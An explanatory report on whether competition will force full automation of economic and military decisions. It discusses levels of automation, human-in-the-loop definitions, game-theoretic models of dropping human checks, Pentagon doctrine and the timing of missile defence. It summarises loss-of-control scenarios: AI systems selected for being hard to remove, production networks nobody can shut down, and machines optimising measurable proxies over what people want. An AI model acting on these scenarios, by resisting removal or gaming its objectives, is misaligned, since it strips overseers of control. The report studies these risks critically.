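# Full automation of economic and military decisions, and whether it is a necessity

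## What does it mean to automate decisions fully, and to call it a necessity?

Decisions are fully automated when no person makes them or can stop them in time, at any level up to the choice of aims. Nobody runs an economy or an army this way today. Some writers, companies and military planners make what this report calls the necessity claim, which is that competition and the demand for speed will bring full automation about, or that societies ought to adopt it. Others reply that the pressure is weaker than it looks, that law or agreement can resist it, or that human oversight has a value the claim leaves out. Much of the disagreement arises because people on both sides use "automation" and "necessity" to mean several different things.

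American warships carry a gun called Phalanx to shoot down missiles that have got past every other defence. According to the U.S. Navy, it can automatically search for a target, evaluate it, track it, fire on it and check whether it has destroyed it. A missile that close may be seconds from impact, and Kunstmann (2025) explains in *Close-in Weapons Systems* that the Navy wanted a response faster than a person can react. Whether to go to war is also a military decision, but it has little else in common with firing the gun. People have already chosen the gun's one aim, while a government considering war must also decide what the country wants. The government has no agreed measure of success, and it usually has days or months to decide.

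Decisions in firms vary in the same way. A trading program sends an order, perhaps within a fraction of a second, when prices meet conditions that somebody wrote into it. A board deciding what the firm is for, such as whether a newspaper company should go on printing newspapers, has no price to react to. People who say that machines already make economic decisions have something like the trading program in mind, and they need a further argument to extend the claim to the board's decision.

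### The decision cycle and the person's place in it

Military writers commonly break a decision into four steps: observe, orient (interpret the information using what one already knows), decide, and act. The scheme comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. Acting changes the situation, and the cycle begins again. Boyd thought the side that completes this cycle faster tends to win, because the slower side keeps reacting to a situation that has already passed. If a person has to approve every round, the cycle can go no faster than that person.

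Engineers arrived at a similar division for a different purpose. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate, and how far. They separated acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action, and let each function range from fully manual to fully automatic. A system can therefore be highly automated in one function and barely automated in another. If software in a command post assembles the radar picture and ranks the threats, but an officer picks the target, the first two functions are mostly automated and the third is mostly manual. This is decision support, in which software gathers, ranks or recommends and a person formally decides.

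For the choice of action, Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-point scale that Sheridan and William Verplank had drawn up earlier. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At levels 2, 3 and 4 it lists the options, narrows them to a few, and suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before going ahead. From level 7 it acts first, and the levels differ mainly in whether the person hears about it afterwards. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether. The step from 5 to 6 matters a great deal because the computer no longer needs a response before it acts, so an operator who has fallen asleep no longer prevents the action.

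Military usage has three coarser terms. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it acts and no person can intervene in time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the Pentagon's version, which comes from its Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A supervised weapon has an operator who can monitor and halt it. A lethal autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets with no further human intervention. The semi-autonomous category even includes "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody steers after launch, so a person can count as in the loop just for having picked the target.

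Those minutes can matter. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a commentary on the pending revision of the Pentagon's rules, describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent to attack a particular tank formation that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then hunts them one by one, it is unclear whether the commander's approval still covers what it hits.

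The same commentary describes the Altius, a drone made by the defence company Anduril that can reportedly run a whole mission by itself. The company has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final call to engage, which puts the operator in the loop. The category therefore depends on how people choose to operate the drone, not on its engineering alone, and they could later choose differently. The three terms also do not measure how well the operator understands what they are approving. Lawyers and philosophers have a separate, stricter standard for that, called meaningful human control.

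### Single decisions, supervision and aims

A weapon with no human in or on the loop still falls well short of full automation. The Congressional Research Service notes that the human judgment US policy requires covers how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and that people can exercise it without controlling the weapon by hand. For example, people mounted the gun on the ship and sent the ship into waters where missiles might come.

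Decisions can be automated at three layers. The first is single decisions, such as whether to fire at an object, buy shares or refuse a loan. The second is the supervision of those decisions, which means watching how they turn out, changing the settings and stopping the system if necessary. The third is the choice of aims, including whether to fight a war or be in a business at all. An organisation could automate any one of these and leave the others to people. Automation is full only when all three run without a person.

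Supervision is the layer that is easiest to overlook. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), illustrates this in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) with a bottle factory whose owner has programmed it for maximum output. The owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He chose the aim himself, but that authority does him little good without supervision quick enough to show him that he chose badly.

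Writing about chess, Wiener also distinguished three layers: tactics, strategy, and the general considerations that should have gone into the strategy. He held that each layer requires studying a much larger past than the one below it. If he was right, a machine's good record at tactics is weak evidence of how well it would handle aims, where the relevant past is long and comparable cases are few.

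Automating decisions is different from automating labour. A program may assign every movement of the thousands of people working in a warehouse, while a factory with no workers may still be directed by its human owner. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes an example from the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon. In it, computers match executives in quality at two tasks, but are a hundred times faster at making investment decisions and only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances. By the principle of comparative advantage, which assigns work to whoever is relatively better at it, the computers should make the investment decisions and the executives should handle the grievances. The executives would then keep their jobs but no longer decide where the capital goes.

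Langlois draws a hopeful conclusion from the principle. He expects the market to move people into work that requires judgment amid ambiguity and surprise, while machines take over work with a well-defined structure, even if machines become better at both. This is a somewhat persuasive answer to fears about employment. It is less reassuring about control, because relative speed and cost determine which decisions people keep making, regardless of how important those decisions are.

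### Four things "necessity" can mean

Someone who calls full automation a necessity may mean that it will happen whatever anybody does. Wiener came close to this when he wrote that the dominance of the machine, which the novelist Samuel Butler had foreseen, comes nearer as machines grow more efficient and operate at a higher psychological level. He was forecasting this outcome rather than recommending it, and he called it a catastrophe.

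Or he may mean that rivals compel it. The Congressional Research Service reports that senior US defence officials have said the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. The compulsion would disappear if competitors held back, so this is a weaker claim than inevitability. The officials were also speaking about a class of weapons, not about automating supervision or the choice of aims.

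A third meaning is that full automation gives the best results. In a 2018 paper on the humanitarian benefits of new weapons technology, the US government argued that automating the identification, tracking, selection and engagement of targets can make strikes more accurate and put fewer civilians at risk. If so, this would be true even for a country with no rivals. But the paper compares more automated functions with less automated ones, and it leaves open whether the same functions would do better still under human supervision.

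Finally, the claim may be moral. Suppose somebody accepts the 2018 paper and adds that a commander must never choose a way of fighting that kills more civilians than an equally effective alternative. If removing the human operator saves lives, then keeping the operator wrongs the people who die as a result, and automation becomes a duty. This argument depends mostly on the added premise, which no accuracy trial could establish.

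A person can hold one of these positions without holding the others. A general may believe that rivals leave him no choice but to automate fully, and also that doing so will leave everyone worse off, including his own side. A philosopher may accept that full automation would produce better results but deny that anyone has a duty to adopt it.

### The argument in four premises

Most arguments that full automation is necessary are based on competition. Here, a human check is any step where a person reviews an automated decision and can change or stop it.

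1. Machines decide faster, more cheaply or better than people.
2. A human check gives up part of that gain.
3. Whoever keeps the check loses to whoever drops it.
4. No law or agreement can hold everyone back.

Therefore all will drop the check.

If the argument works, it shows that rivals compel automation and, given premise 4, that automation is coming. It does not show that the results will be best for anyone, and it has no bearing on whether anyone has a duty to automate. To establish full automation, it also has to work three times. If it succeeds for missile defence and share trading but fails for boards and cabinets, it supports only the automation of many single decisions, which is much less.

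The premise that machines decide "faster, more cheaply or better" contains three claims, which need separate tests. Speed and cost can be measured directly. Testing "better" requires giving people and machines the same cases, with known outcomes and an agreed way of scoring them. The premise gains support if machines do better on unusual cases as well as routine ones, and loses it wherever people, or people working with machines, do better. For some decisions, nobody can run this test. Wiener observed that no one could train a machine for nuclear war on real experience, since enough experience would probably have wiped out humanity already. The machine would have to learn from war games, and its results would be only as reliable as the simulation. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may choose a strategy that wins on points but destroys the country.

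Premise 2 is that *d* > *c*, where *d* is what the actor loses to a check through delay and wages, and *c* is the losses the check prevents by catching mistakes. Trials that compare a machine alone with the same machine plus a reviewer can settle this case by case. The premise fails where reviewers catch errors that would cause large losses, and also where the decision can wait, so that delay does no harm. Much depends on the kind of check. Approving every order slows a trading desk badly, while a limit on total losses set the evening before adds almost no time to each order.

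In premise 3, "loses" could mean making slightly less profit or going out of business. Competitive pressure is the loss of profit, market share or security that an actor suffers by keeping a check its rivals drop, here roughly *d* − *c*. It forces the actor to drop the check only if it exceeds *m*, the largest disadvantage the actor can survive. Evidence that it does would be firms or armed forces that kept their checks and were destroyed by rivals otherwise much like them. Evidence that it doesn't would be firms that have kept checks for decades and prospered, or automated rivals that ruined themselves. Because *c* counts only the actor's own losses, it leaves out harm to other people (an external cost), so a check may benefit society overall and still put the firm that keeps it at a disadvantage.

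The last premise is a universal negative, so in its strict form it would be refuted by a single durable agreement among serious competitors over an equally tempting advantage. Its defenders would then say that automated decisions are harder to police than whatever that agreement covered. The useful evidence would then be whether an inspector could tell that a rival had dropped its checks, and what would happen to the rival next. Detection might be difficult. With the Altius drone, for example, moving the operator from in the loop to on the loop could be a change of procedure that leaves the aircraft looking the same. Evidence that states had broken earlier bans unnoticed would support the premise.

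### Simon, Wiener and Weizenbaum

Most of these ideas were in print by 1960. That year Simon contributed an essay called "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" to a volume marking the tenth anniversary of the business school at Carnegie Tech. In the passage that Langlois quotes, he predicted that in much less than twenty-five years it would be technically possible to substitute machines "for any and all human functions in organizations". He was wrong about the date, but his caveat that such a capability "says nothing of how we shall use them" has lasted better. *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), a RAND Corporation paper, had already made the same point, that as the technical problems are solved, the choice between person and computer depends on economic and other consequences. On this view, premise 1 could be entirely true and the conclusion would still depend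 on the other three.

In *Science* in May 1960, Wiener warned that people may be free in theory to criticise what a machine does, but their criticism may arrive long after it has ceased to matter. One reason was the machine's speed, and the other was that programming a machine to learn leaves its designers without a working understanding of how it reaches its conclusions. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles are sound but send back no report of where the limbs are, so the patient cannot stand. An operator who has a stop button but no idea when to press it is in much the same state, which is a problem for anyone who relies on a human on the loop. Advocates of full automation cite people's slowness as a reason to remove them, whereas Wiener saw it as a reason to make quite sure, before starting the machine, that the purpose put into it is the one we really want.

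Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to the subject after users of ELIZA, the chatbot he released in 1966, alarmed him by taking it for intelligent. By 1972, he was worried that people would find it hard to contest a computer's decision once no human answered for it (Berry, 2023, *The Limits of Computation*). His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) distinguishes choosing, which is the product of judgment, from deciding, which Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises as a computation that can ultimately be programmed. In the central passage, quoted in Berry (2024), *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may sometimes get them right, but that they "ought not be given such tasks".

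He could have accepted all four premises about competition and still held this view, because he objects to the idea that correct answers entitle a machine to the job. The passage gives two reasons. The first is that a computer always and necessarily reaches its answer on a basis that no human being should be willing to accept. The second is that we do not now have any way of making computers wise. A better machine might some day meet the second objection, but the first would apply to it as much as to the computers of 1976.

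## Why would competitors give up control they want to keep?

Most generals and chief executives would rather stay in charge. According to Premise 3, they might still hand decisions to machines because whoever keeps a human check loses to whoever drops it. A government that sees a rival pull ahead may reluctantly copy it, or may refuse and lose markets or territory to the rival. Either way, the arrangement that wins competitions eventually becomes the only one left, even if nobody wanted it.

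### Competition as a form of selection

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, set out this mechanism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinism is roughly the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society along the way. Dafoe observed that scholars used the phrase mainly to dismiss one another's claims. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled that earlier writers, including Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul, had described technology almost as an agent that people merely serve. Their critics examined history in detail and found only people making decisions. Nothing predetermined the bicycle's shape, for example, because its early developers had several competing ideas of what it should become.

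Dafoe argued that determinists and their opponents can both be right, at different scales. Individual inventions have messy histories, but over centuries societies have steadily used more energy, put up taller buildings and travelled faster. He attributed the steadiness of these trends to military and economic competition. Opponents of determinism liked to say that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replied that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Once one group gains an advantage by using a technology, the other groups must adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

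This process can leave people worse off. Dafoe gives farming as an example. The evidence suggests that the median person's health and welfare fell for a long stretch between the agricultural and industrial revolutions. If farming spread anyway because it fed more people (and more soldiers) per acre, its spread is weak evidence that people welcomed it.

The mechanism works only if competition is strong enough to harm those who fall behind and the new arrangement brings an advantage that matters in that competition. Dafoe emphasizes scale most. The pattern should appear across many competitors and long periods but may not show in one firm's choices in a given year, so it is a poor guide to what a particular army will do by 2030.

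In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad studied how states adopted new technologies over two hundred years to test whether competition between states has this effect. They found that adoption was faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. Changes in concentration came before changes in adoption, and government policies to promote technology were associated with worries about rising international competition. This is fairly good evidence that rivalry speeds up adoption, but it also means that the pressure to adopt varies with how power is distributed among states. Adopting a technology is also different from removing people from decisions, since a government can use computers throughout its ministries and still leave the decisions to ministers.

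Selection arguments are also easy to misuse. The political scientist Samuel Bagg thinks some version of the Darwinian claim about culture is quite likely true, but he denies that social scientists must therefore change their methods substantially. An arrangement can survive through luck or because a law protects it. It is circular to infer an advantage from an arrangement's survival and then use that advantage to explain the survival. Using Dafoe's mechanism properly therefore requires measuring the advantage separately from survival.

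### A game between two rivals

A small game shows how competition can push both sides into something neither wants. Rivals A and B each decide whether to keep a human check or drop it. Whoever drops it makes a real gain *g* from faster and cheaper decisions. It also takes *s* from its rival, in customers or military advantage, so the rival loses exactly what it wins. Its unchecked errors cost it *d*, and they cost the other side *e*, which is an external cost. (The letters are new here, and *d* no longer stands for the cost of delay.)

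Whatever B does, A changes its own result by *g* + *s* − *d* when it drops the check. If *g* + *s* > *d*, dropping is therefore A's dominant choice, meaning that it is better for A whether B keeps its check or not. B is in the same position. But when both drop their checks, the two transfers cancel out and each side ends up with *g* − *d* − *e*. That is worse than if both had kept them whenever *g* < *d* + *e*. Both conditions hold if *g* = 1 and the other three are each 2:

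| | B keeps the check | B drops the check |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the check** | A 0, B 0 | A −4, B +1 |
| **A drops the check** | A +1, B −4 | A −3, B −3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A is better off dropping its check whether B keeps its own (+1 instead of 0) or drops it (−3 instead of −4). The same is true for B, so both drop their checks and end up at −3.

In this example, the gain from speed is smaller than the loss from errors, even counting only the errors that fall on the actor itself, so a monopolist would keep the check. Dropping it is attractive because of *s*, which is worth nothing to the two rivals combined. Competition can therefore spread a machine that makes worse decisions than people do, provided its adopters take enough from those who refuse it. If *g* were 5, both sides would gain 1 by dropping their checks, and there would be no dilemma. Many enthusiasts for automation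 think we are in this second situation, so their disagreement with the pessimists is partly about the size of *g*.

Now suppose that each side bears all the harm it causes, so that *d* = 4 and *e* = 0. The total harm is unchanged, and both sides would still end up at −3 if they both dropped their checks. But a lone dropper now gets −1 instead of +1, and keeping the check becomes the dominant choice. Liability law or a treaty may or may not be able to shift the harm in this way, but if one did, it would give each side a reason to keep its check without making the machines any safer.

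The game also assumes that the rivals meet only once. Suppose they play every year, and each values next year's result at a fraction δ of this year's. Each keeps its check as long as the other does, and drops it permanently if the other cheats. Cheating then earns +1 this year and −3 every year afterwards, which is a net loss for any rival whose δ is above a quarter. This threshold is low, but it assumes the victim notices straight away. If the victim needs *k* years to notice, restraint requires δ to the power *k* to be at least a quarter, so a ten-year delay requires a δ of about 0.87. Restraint also breaks down if a rival can end the game by cheating in the first round and winning decisively.

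The payoffs here are invented. They show that premise 3 is coherent, and that whether it is true in a given market or arms race depends on four quantities that somebody would have to estimate.

### How fast would selection work?

Even if no competitor ever changes its mind about keeping control, those that operate without human checks can outgrow the rest. Suppose firms without human checks have 1% of a market and grow 5 percentage points a year faster than everyone else. The ratio of their sales to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and grows exponentially at 5% a year, so it reaches 1 to 1 after ln(99)/0.05 years, or about 92 years. This would take about 15 years with an advantage of 30 points, and about 460 years with an advantage of 1 point.

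These predictions differ greatly, although the unchecked firms eventually win in all three. Over 92 years, laws and technologies will change many times, and the advantage could easily disappear before it has much effect. Fifteen years is roughly the time a difficult international agreement might take. Copying would shorten all of these periods, because a cautious firm that sees others prosper can drop its own check instead of going bankrupt.

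The growth advantage also has to be measured net of disasters, which is hard to do from a short record. If unchecked firms grow 5 points faster in ordinary years but each has a 3% chance every year of an error that destroys it, their advantage as a group is only about 2 points, and they would need well over two centuries to reach half the market. After ten years, however, about 74% of them will have had no disaster, and anyone who looks only at these survivors will see a 5-point advantage. Rivals might then drop their own checks because of an estimate that is more than twice the true figure.

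### The argument applied to AI

Several researchers have used this kind of reasoning to warn about AI. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano noted that machine learning is better at pursuing goals we can measure than goals we can't. For instance, a police force can more easily train a system to lower reported crime than to make people safe. In his scenario, measured results keep improving as such systems take over more decisions, but people gradually lose the ability to tell whether things are going well, or to do much if they aren't. Some states may slow this process, but Christiano expected them to fall behind economically and militarily.

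Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes how competition could push companies to give up control. "Multipolar" means that there are many powerful actors and none is in control. In his main story, companies buy software to assist managers, then find that it can replace them, including the chief executive. The more automated companies make deals faster and trade increasingly with each other. Eventually they form a production network that nobody can shut down, and it uses up resources that people need to live. Critch emphasises that this could happen even if no single company or machine were the villain. In his account, the process doesn't depend on particular actors, so if one board refuses to automate, another company takes its place.

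Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, went further in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that AI systems meet the three conditions for evolution by natural selection: they vary, later versions inherit features from earlier ones, and some versions spread more than others. In Dafoe's theory, competition selects among societies and their arrangements. Hendrycks's argument adds selection among the AIs themselves, and the AI that spreads most may be one that is good at making itself hard to remove, even if it doesn't serve its owner well. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a less dramatic loss of control, in which organisations hand over one task after another because each handover benefits them, and come to depend on the result until taking the decisions back would be too disruptive.

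These stories are plausible and fit the game above. But none of these works establishes how much faster an organisation grows when it drops its human checks, and the arithmetic shows that the outcome depends heavily on that number. The works are also all warnings. Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed that states deter one another from racing towards superintelligence, which would make little sense if competition had already settled the outcome.

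### The claim that the future is already written

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, draw the opposite lesson in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water. They argue that we'll develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever we choose, and that our only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for somebody else to do it.

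Their main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day, 14 February 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science and that single discoveries needed special explanation. Kelly (2010) had already made this argument in *Convergence*, citing similar coincidences, such as the half-dozen men who claimed to have invented the electric railway. He took them as a sign that history would produce much the same sequence of inventions if we could run it again.

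Barnett and his co-founders add that societies with no contact also converge. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, a monarch, a nobility, tax officials and a professional army, though the Aztecs had developed separately from the Spanish for over 10,000 years.

They also address counterexamples. Countries have restricted nuclear power, but coal and gas do nearly the same job, so those countries gave up little. A better test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Human cloning has apparently been restrained, but it would take many decades to bring any competitive advantage, and it has been feasible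 for only about a generation. They propose a general rule that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".

This argument is stronger than its critics sometimes allow, because it explains why a single company that refuses to build automation will probably achieve little, and the game leads to the same conclusion. Still, simultaneous invention is weaker evidence than it looks. Hall and Héroult, or Bell and Gray, shared the same body of science and similar markets. Their cases show that no single inventor was indispensable, but not that a society, or several societies acting together, could not have chosen otherwise. The evidence is also selective, because a list of things invented more than once leaves out anything that was never invented.

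Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* disputes the convergence evidence. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to keep individual people economically useful, so he has a product to sell, just as Mechanize does. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals, but Drago replies that they could still have used handcarts and wheelbarrows. Another essay, *No True Scotland*, adds that the city of Cahokia in North America developed a complex hierarchy without a writing system, and argues that surprising cases like this should count even though they come from distant times and places.

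Drago's more serious charge is that the theory can't be proven wrong. If people adopt a technology, its defenders can say it offered a decisive advantage, and if people don't, they can say it didn't or that not enough time has passed. Selection arguments tend to become circular in this way, and the theory's treatment of cloning comes close. One reader who discussed the essay online thought that cloning geniuses would bring an immense advantage, so the size of the advantage is also in dispute. Barnett and his co-founders could answer the charge by estimating a technology's advantage in advance and predicting which bans will fail.

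Drago also thinks we can change which technology wins. Governments and investors supported renewable energy while it was still too expensive, and now it competes with fossil fuels on price. He hopes that AI that assists people could follow the same path, since it has many more potential customers than software that replaces them and could therefore improve faster. He admits this is speculative. Renewables are still a useful example, because governments and investors made them succeed by changing what competition rewarded, without having to defeat it. Dafoe gives similar advice. When critics told him that talk of inevitability robs citizens of their agency, he answered that people trying to shape history should put their effort where it will have a lasting effect and avoid places where the system would fully counteract it.

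Jan Kulveit, a researcher known for the thesis that people could lose control of their institutions gradually, objects that the essay treats humanity's ability to coordinate as fixed. He argues that humanity is not very coordinated now but might become so, and that a civilisation that acted intentionally could choose its path. He sees a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build replacements for human labour. His objection challenges premise 4 by establishing that better coordination is possible, but he doesn't say how likely it is. One person who replied to him thought that the people building coordination tools had almost no chance of winning.

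The replies to Kulveit contain some better historical cases. China kept the secret of silk production from spreading west for several centuries after the Silk Road opened, despite the enormous rewards for stealing it. Rivals therefore don't always get a valuable technology quickly, but China kept making silk itself, so this isn't an example of a country giving up an advantage. Japan after its civil wars fits better, since it did fairly well for a long time without racing to adopt new technology. But Japan was isolated, and Dafoe's mechanism predicts weak pressure in isolated countries. Another commenter observed that even if a car is certain to stop, its passengers care whether it brakes or hits a wall. Delay might therefore be worth a great deal even if full automation is coming.

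In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) study the debate over whether artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking) will transform society. They conclude that the two camps disagree less about the technology than about philosophical questions, such as how technology develops and how far ahead anybody can predict it. In their view, those who say transformation is inevitable need strong arguments for that claim. They also point out that believing in inevitability creates competitive pressure, because believers want to get there first.

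The players act on what they think *s* is. Suppose a rival's unchecked system would take only 0.5 from us, so that *g* + *s* − *d* is 1 + 0.5 − 2, or −0.5. Both sides should then keep their checks. But if both have read that the first to automate will win everything, they may drop their checks anyway and end up at −3. A forecast that automation is inevitable can therefore bring it about, which is a reason to demand good evidence before repeating the forecast.

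### From inventing a machine to handing it every decision

Even if Barnett and his co-founders are right about invention, simultaneous invention is evidence only about whether the machine will exist. Full automation of decisions requires several further steps. Somebody has to put the machine to use, then remove the person who checks it, and then remove people from supervising it and choosing its aims. Everyone else then has to do the same.

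A technology can exist long before it is widely used. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, found that electrical innovations took many decades to spread through the branches of armed forces, and that militaries got the full benefit only if the civilian economy had a strong base of electrical talent and industry. In a more extreme case, the Aztecs had the wheel but hardly used it. AI may well spread faster than electricity did, since copying software is easier than rewiring a navy, but retraining staff and reorganising departments still takes time.

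Nuclear weapons, which Mechanize's founders consider the true test, also show the difference between having a technology and making decisions about it. Competition did lead several countries to build them, but as one of the replies to Kulveit points out, the number of warheads has fallen since its Cold War peak, and governments have refrained from using them. The game may explain this restraint. A country that fires nuclear weapons at another nuclear power can expect terrible retaliation, so it is better off holding back because it would suffer much of the harm it causes. The same calculation may not protect human checks on ordinary decisions, where the harm often falls on people who can't retaliate.

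The essay's argument for the later steps uses the example of cleaning rooms. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can clean only the room they are in, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with no human workers. This is a good argument for automating the labour and single decisions about what to pick up. If a person had to spend a minute approving each room, a thousand rooms would take nearly seventeen hours. But if the owner spends one hour a week deciding which buildings the robots should clean and whether to stay in the cleaning business, that is 3.6 seconds per robot, so a rival who automated those decisions too would save almost nothing.

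The pressure to save time is therefore strongest for frequent, small decisions and weakest for rare, large ones. The claim that competition will also take the choice of aims away from people needs a different argument, namely that machines will choose better. "Better" here would mean more likely to make the firm or state grow. An owner might want the firm to stay small, or to treat its customers kindly at some expense, and a firm whose machine was free to drop those aims could outgrow one whose machine wasn't. Critch's story makes a similar argument, which could be right, but the examples of aluminium and telephones are not evidence for it.

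People might also keep the decision formally but lose it in practice. Kulveit quotes Barnett's 2023 comment, written two years before the essay, about how AI was most likely to go wrong. In that scenario, people stop working once their labour is worth little and hand the AIs "all the keys of power" while keeping their titles. Barnett thought then that this would be very bad, but gave it no more than a 50% chance, mainly because nobody in the scenario is deceiving anyone, so people could use AI to foresee it and ask how to prevent it. In his reply to Kulveit, he says he still largely agrees with the comment but worded it badly. He objects to AIs taking power by force, but now says a peaceful, voluntary transfer would probably be good or at least neutral.

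## Is war becoming too fast for human decisions?

Military writers give three separate reasons for taking people out of combat decisions. The first is speed, because an enemy weapon can arrive before a person can react. The second is number, because even a slow battle can produce more targets than the operators can look at. The third is lost communication, because if the enemy jams the radio signal between a drone and its operator, the drone must act alone or fail, however much time there is. People often treat all three as problems of speed, but they have different remedies, some of which keep a person in the decision. A longer-range radar gives the person more time to react, extra operators can look at more targets, and a cable between the drone and its operator can't be jammed.

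### From Adams's forecast to the 2026 doctrine

The general argument dates back to at least 2001, when the US Army War College's journal, *Parameters*, published Adams's *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*. Adams wrote that robotic weapons were "taking us to a place where we may not want to go" and that we probably could not avoid going there, as quoted in Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018).

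Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second most senior civilian, made the argument depend on rivals when he asked in 2016 how the United States would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" while American machines were still only helping people. Paul Scharre, who studies military technology at the Center for a New American Security, quotes more of the question on a slide, where Work supposes that the Terminators could decide faster "even if they're bad". Work was worried that a machine could make worse decisions than a person and still win, and the game between two rivals shows that this can happen. But Work only raised the possibility, and a weapon that makes bad decisions quickly may also waste its ammunition or hit its own side.

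According to the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*, he told an audience in March 2016 that the United States would "not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision". He made an exception for things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. He also thought authoritarian governments might like autonomous weapons because such weapons would let a handful of leaders act without relying on the judgment of their troops.

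Ten years later, the Pentagon wrote a conditional version of the argument into its doctrine on joint targeting, the official procedure by which US forces decide what to fire at. It approved the revision in April 2026 without announcing it, and Bloomberg News reported on it in June after reviewing the document. A new chapter on the future of targeting predicts a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

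Human monitoring and complete autonomy are different arrangements. Monitoring means a human is on the loop, while a completely autonomous system presumably has nobody in or on it, and a force could adopt monitoring without ever adopting complete autonomy. The authors also write that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which they do not supply. They warn against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and they write that commanders are responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever tools they use.

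A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future, so both accounts could be accurate. The Joint Staff said that the revision drew on exercises, wargames and an assessment of the future security environment. The Pentagon has not published the document, so outsiders can't judge how well these sources support the phrase "may require". Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon is planning such a command and has set near-term deadlines for it in an internal memo.

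### How many seconds does a person have?

The speed argument is easiest to check at sea. The curve of the Earth hides a missile flying just above the waves from a ship's radar until the missile is fairly close. The usual formula for the maximum detection distance in kilometres is 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the radar's and the missile's heights in metres. For a radar 25 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, this gives about 30 km. A missile flying at 850 metres a second, roughly two and a half times the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 35 seconds. One flying at 300 metres a second takes 100 seconds.

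The crew can't spend all of this time deciding. Suppose the ship's interceptors fly at 1,000 metres a second and must destroy the faster missile at least 5 km away. The last useful shot has to leave about 24 seconds after the missile appears, when it is some 9 km off. If the crew wants to save that shot for a second attempt after a first interceptor misses, it has to launch the first one within about 15 seconds, because that interceptor needs 9 seconds to reach the missile. Against the slower missile, the same calculation gives about 72 seconds.

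In 15 seconds, an alert person can press a button but can't find out much about what is coming. If four missiles arrive together and each approval takes 5 seconds, time runs out before the fourth is approved. The case for automation is strong here, and navies accepted it long ago when they installed guns like Phalanx. The American Security Project, a think tank, cites Phalanx in its autonomous mode as an example of a system with a human "on the loop", who can abort an attack. With only a few seconds left, that power may be of little use. Aegis, a defence system on warships, and Patriot, its land-based counterpart, can also run in an "auto-fire" mode. A writer in Quillette counts both as lethal autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's own definition, so the question of whether to field such weapons at all is partly out of date.

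These systems have a fairly narrow job. They mostly shoot at missiles, which carry nobody, and few harmless objects approach a warship at 850 metres a second. Airliners cruise at around 250 metres a second, so the slower missile is easier to confuse with one if speed is the only clue, but it also leaves the crew over a minute to check. Patriot has shot down friendly aircraft, so a system with a narrow job shouldn't be assumed to be safe.

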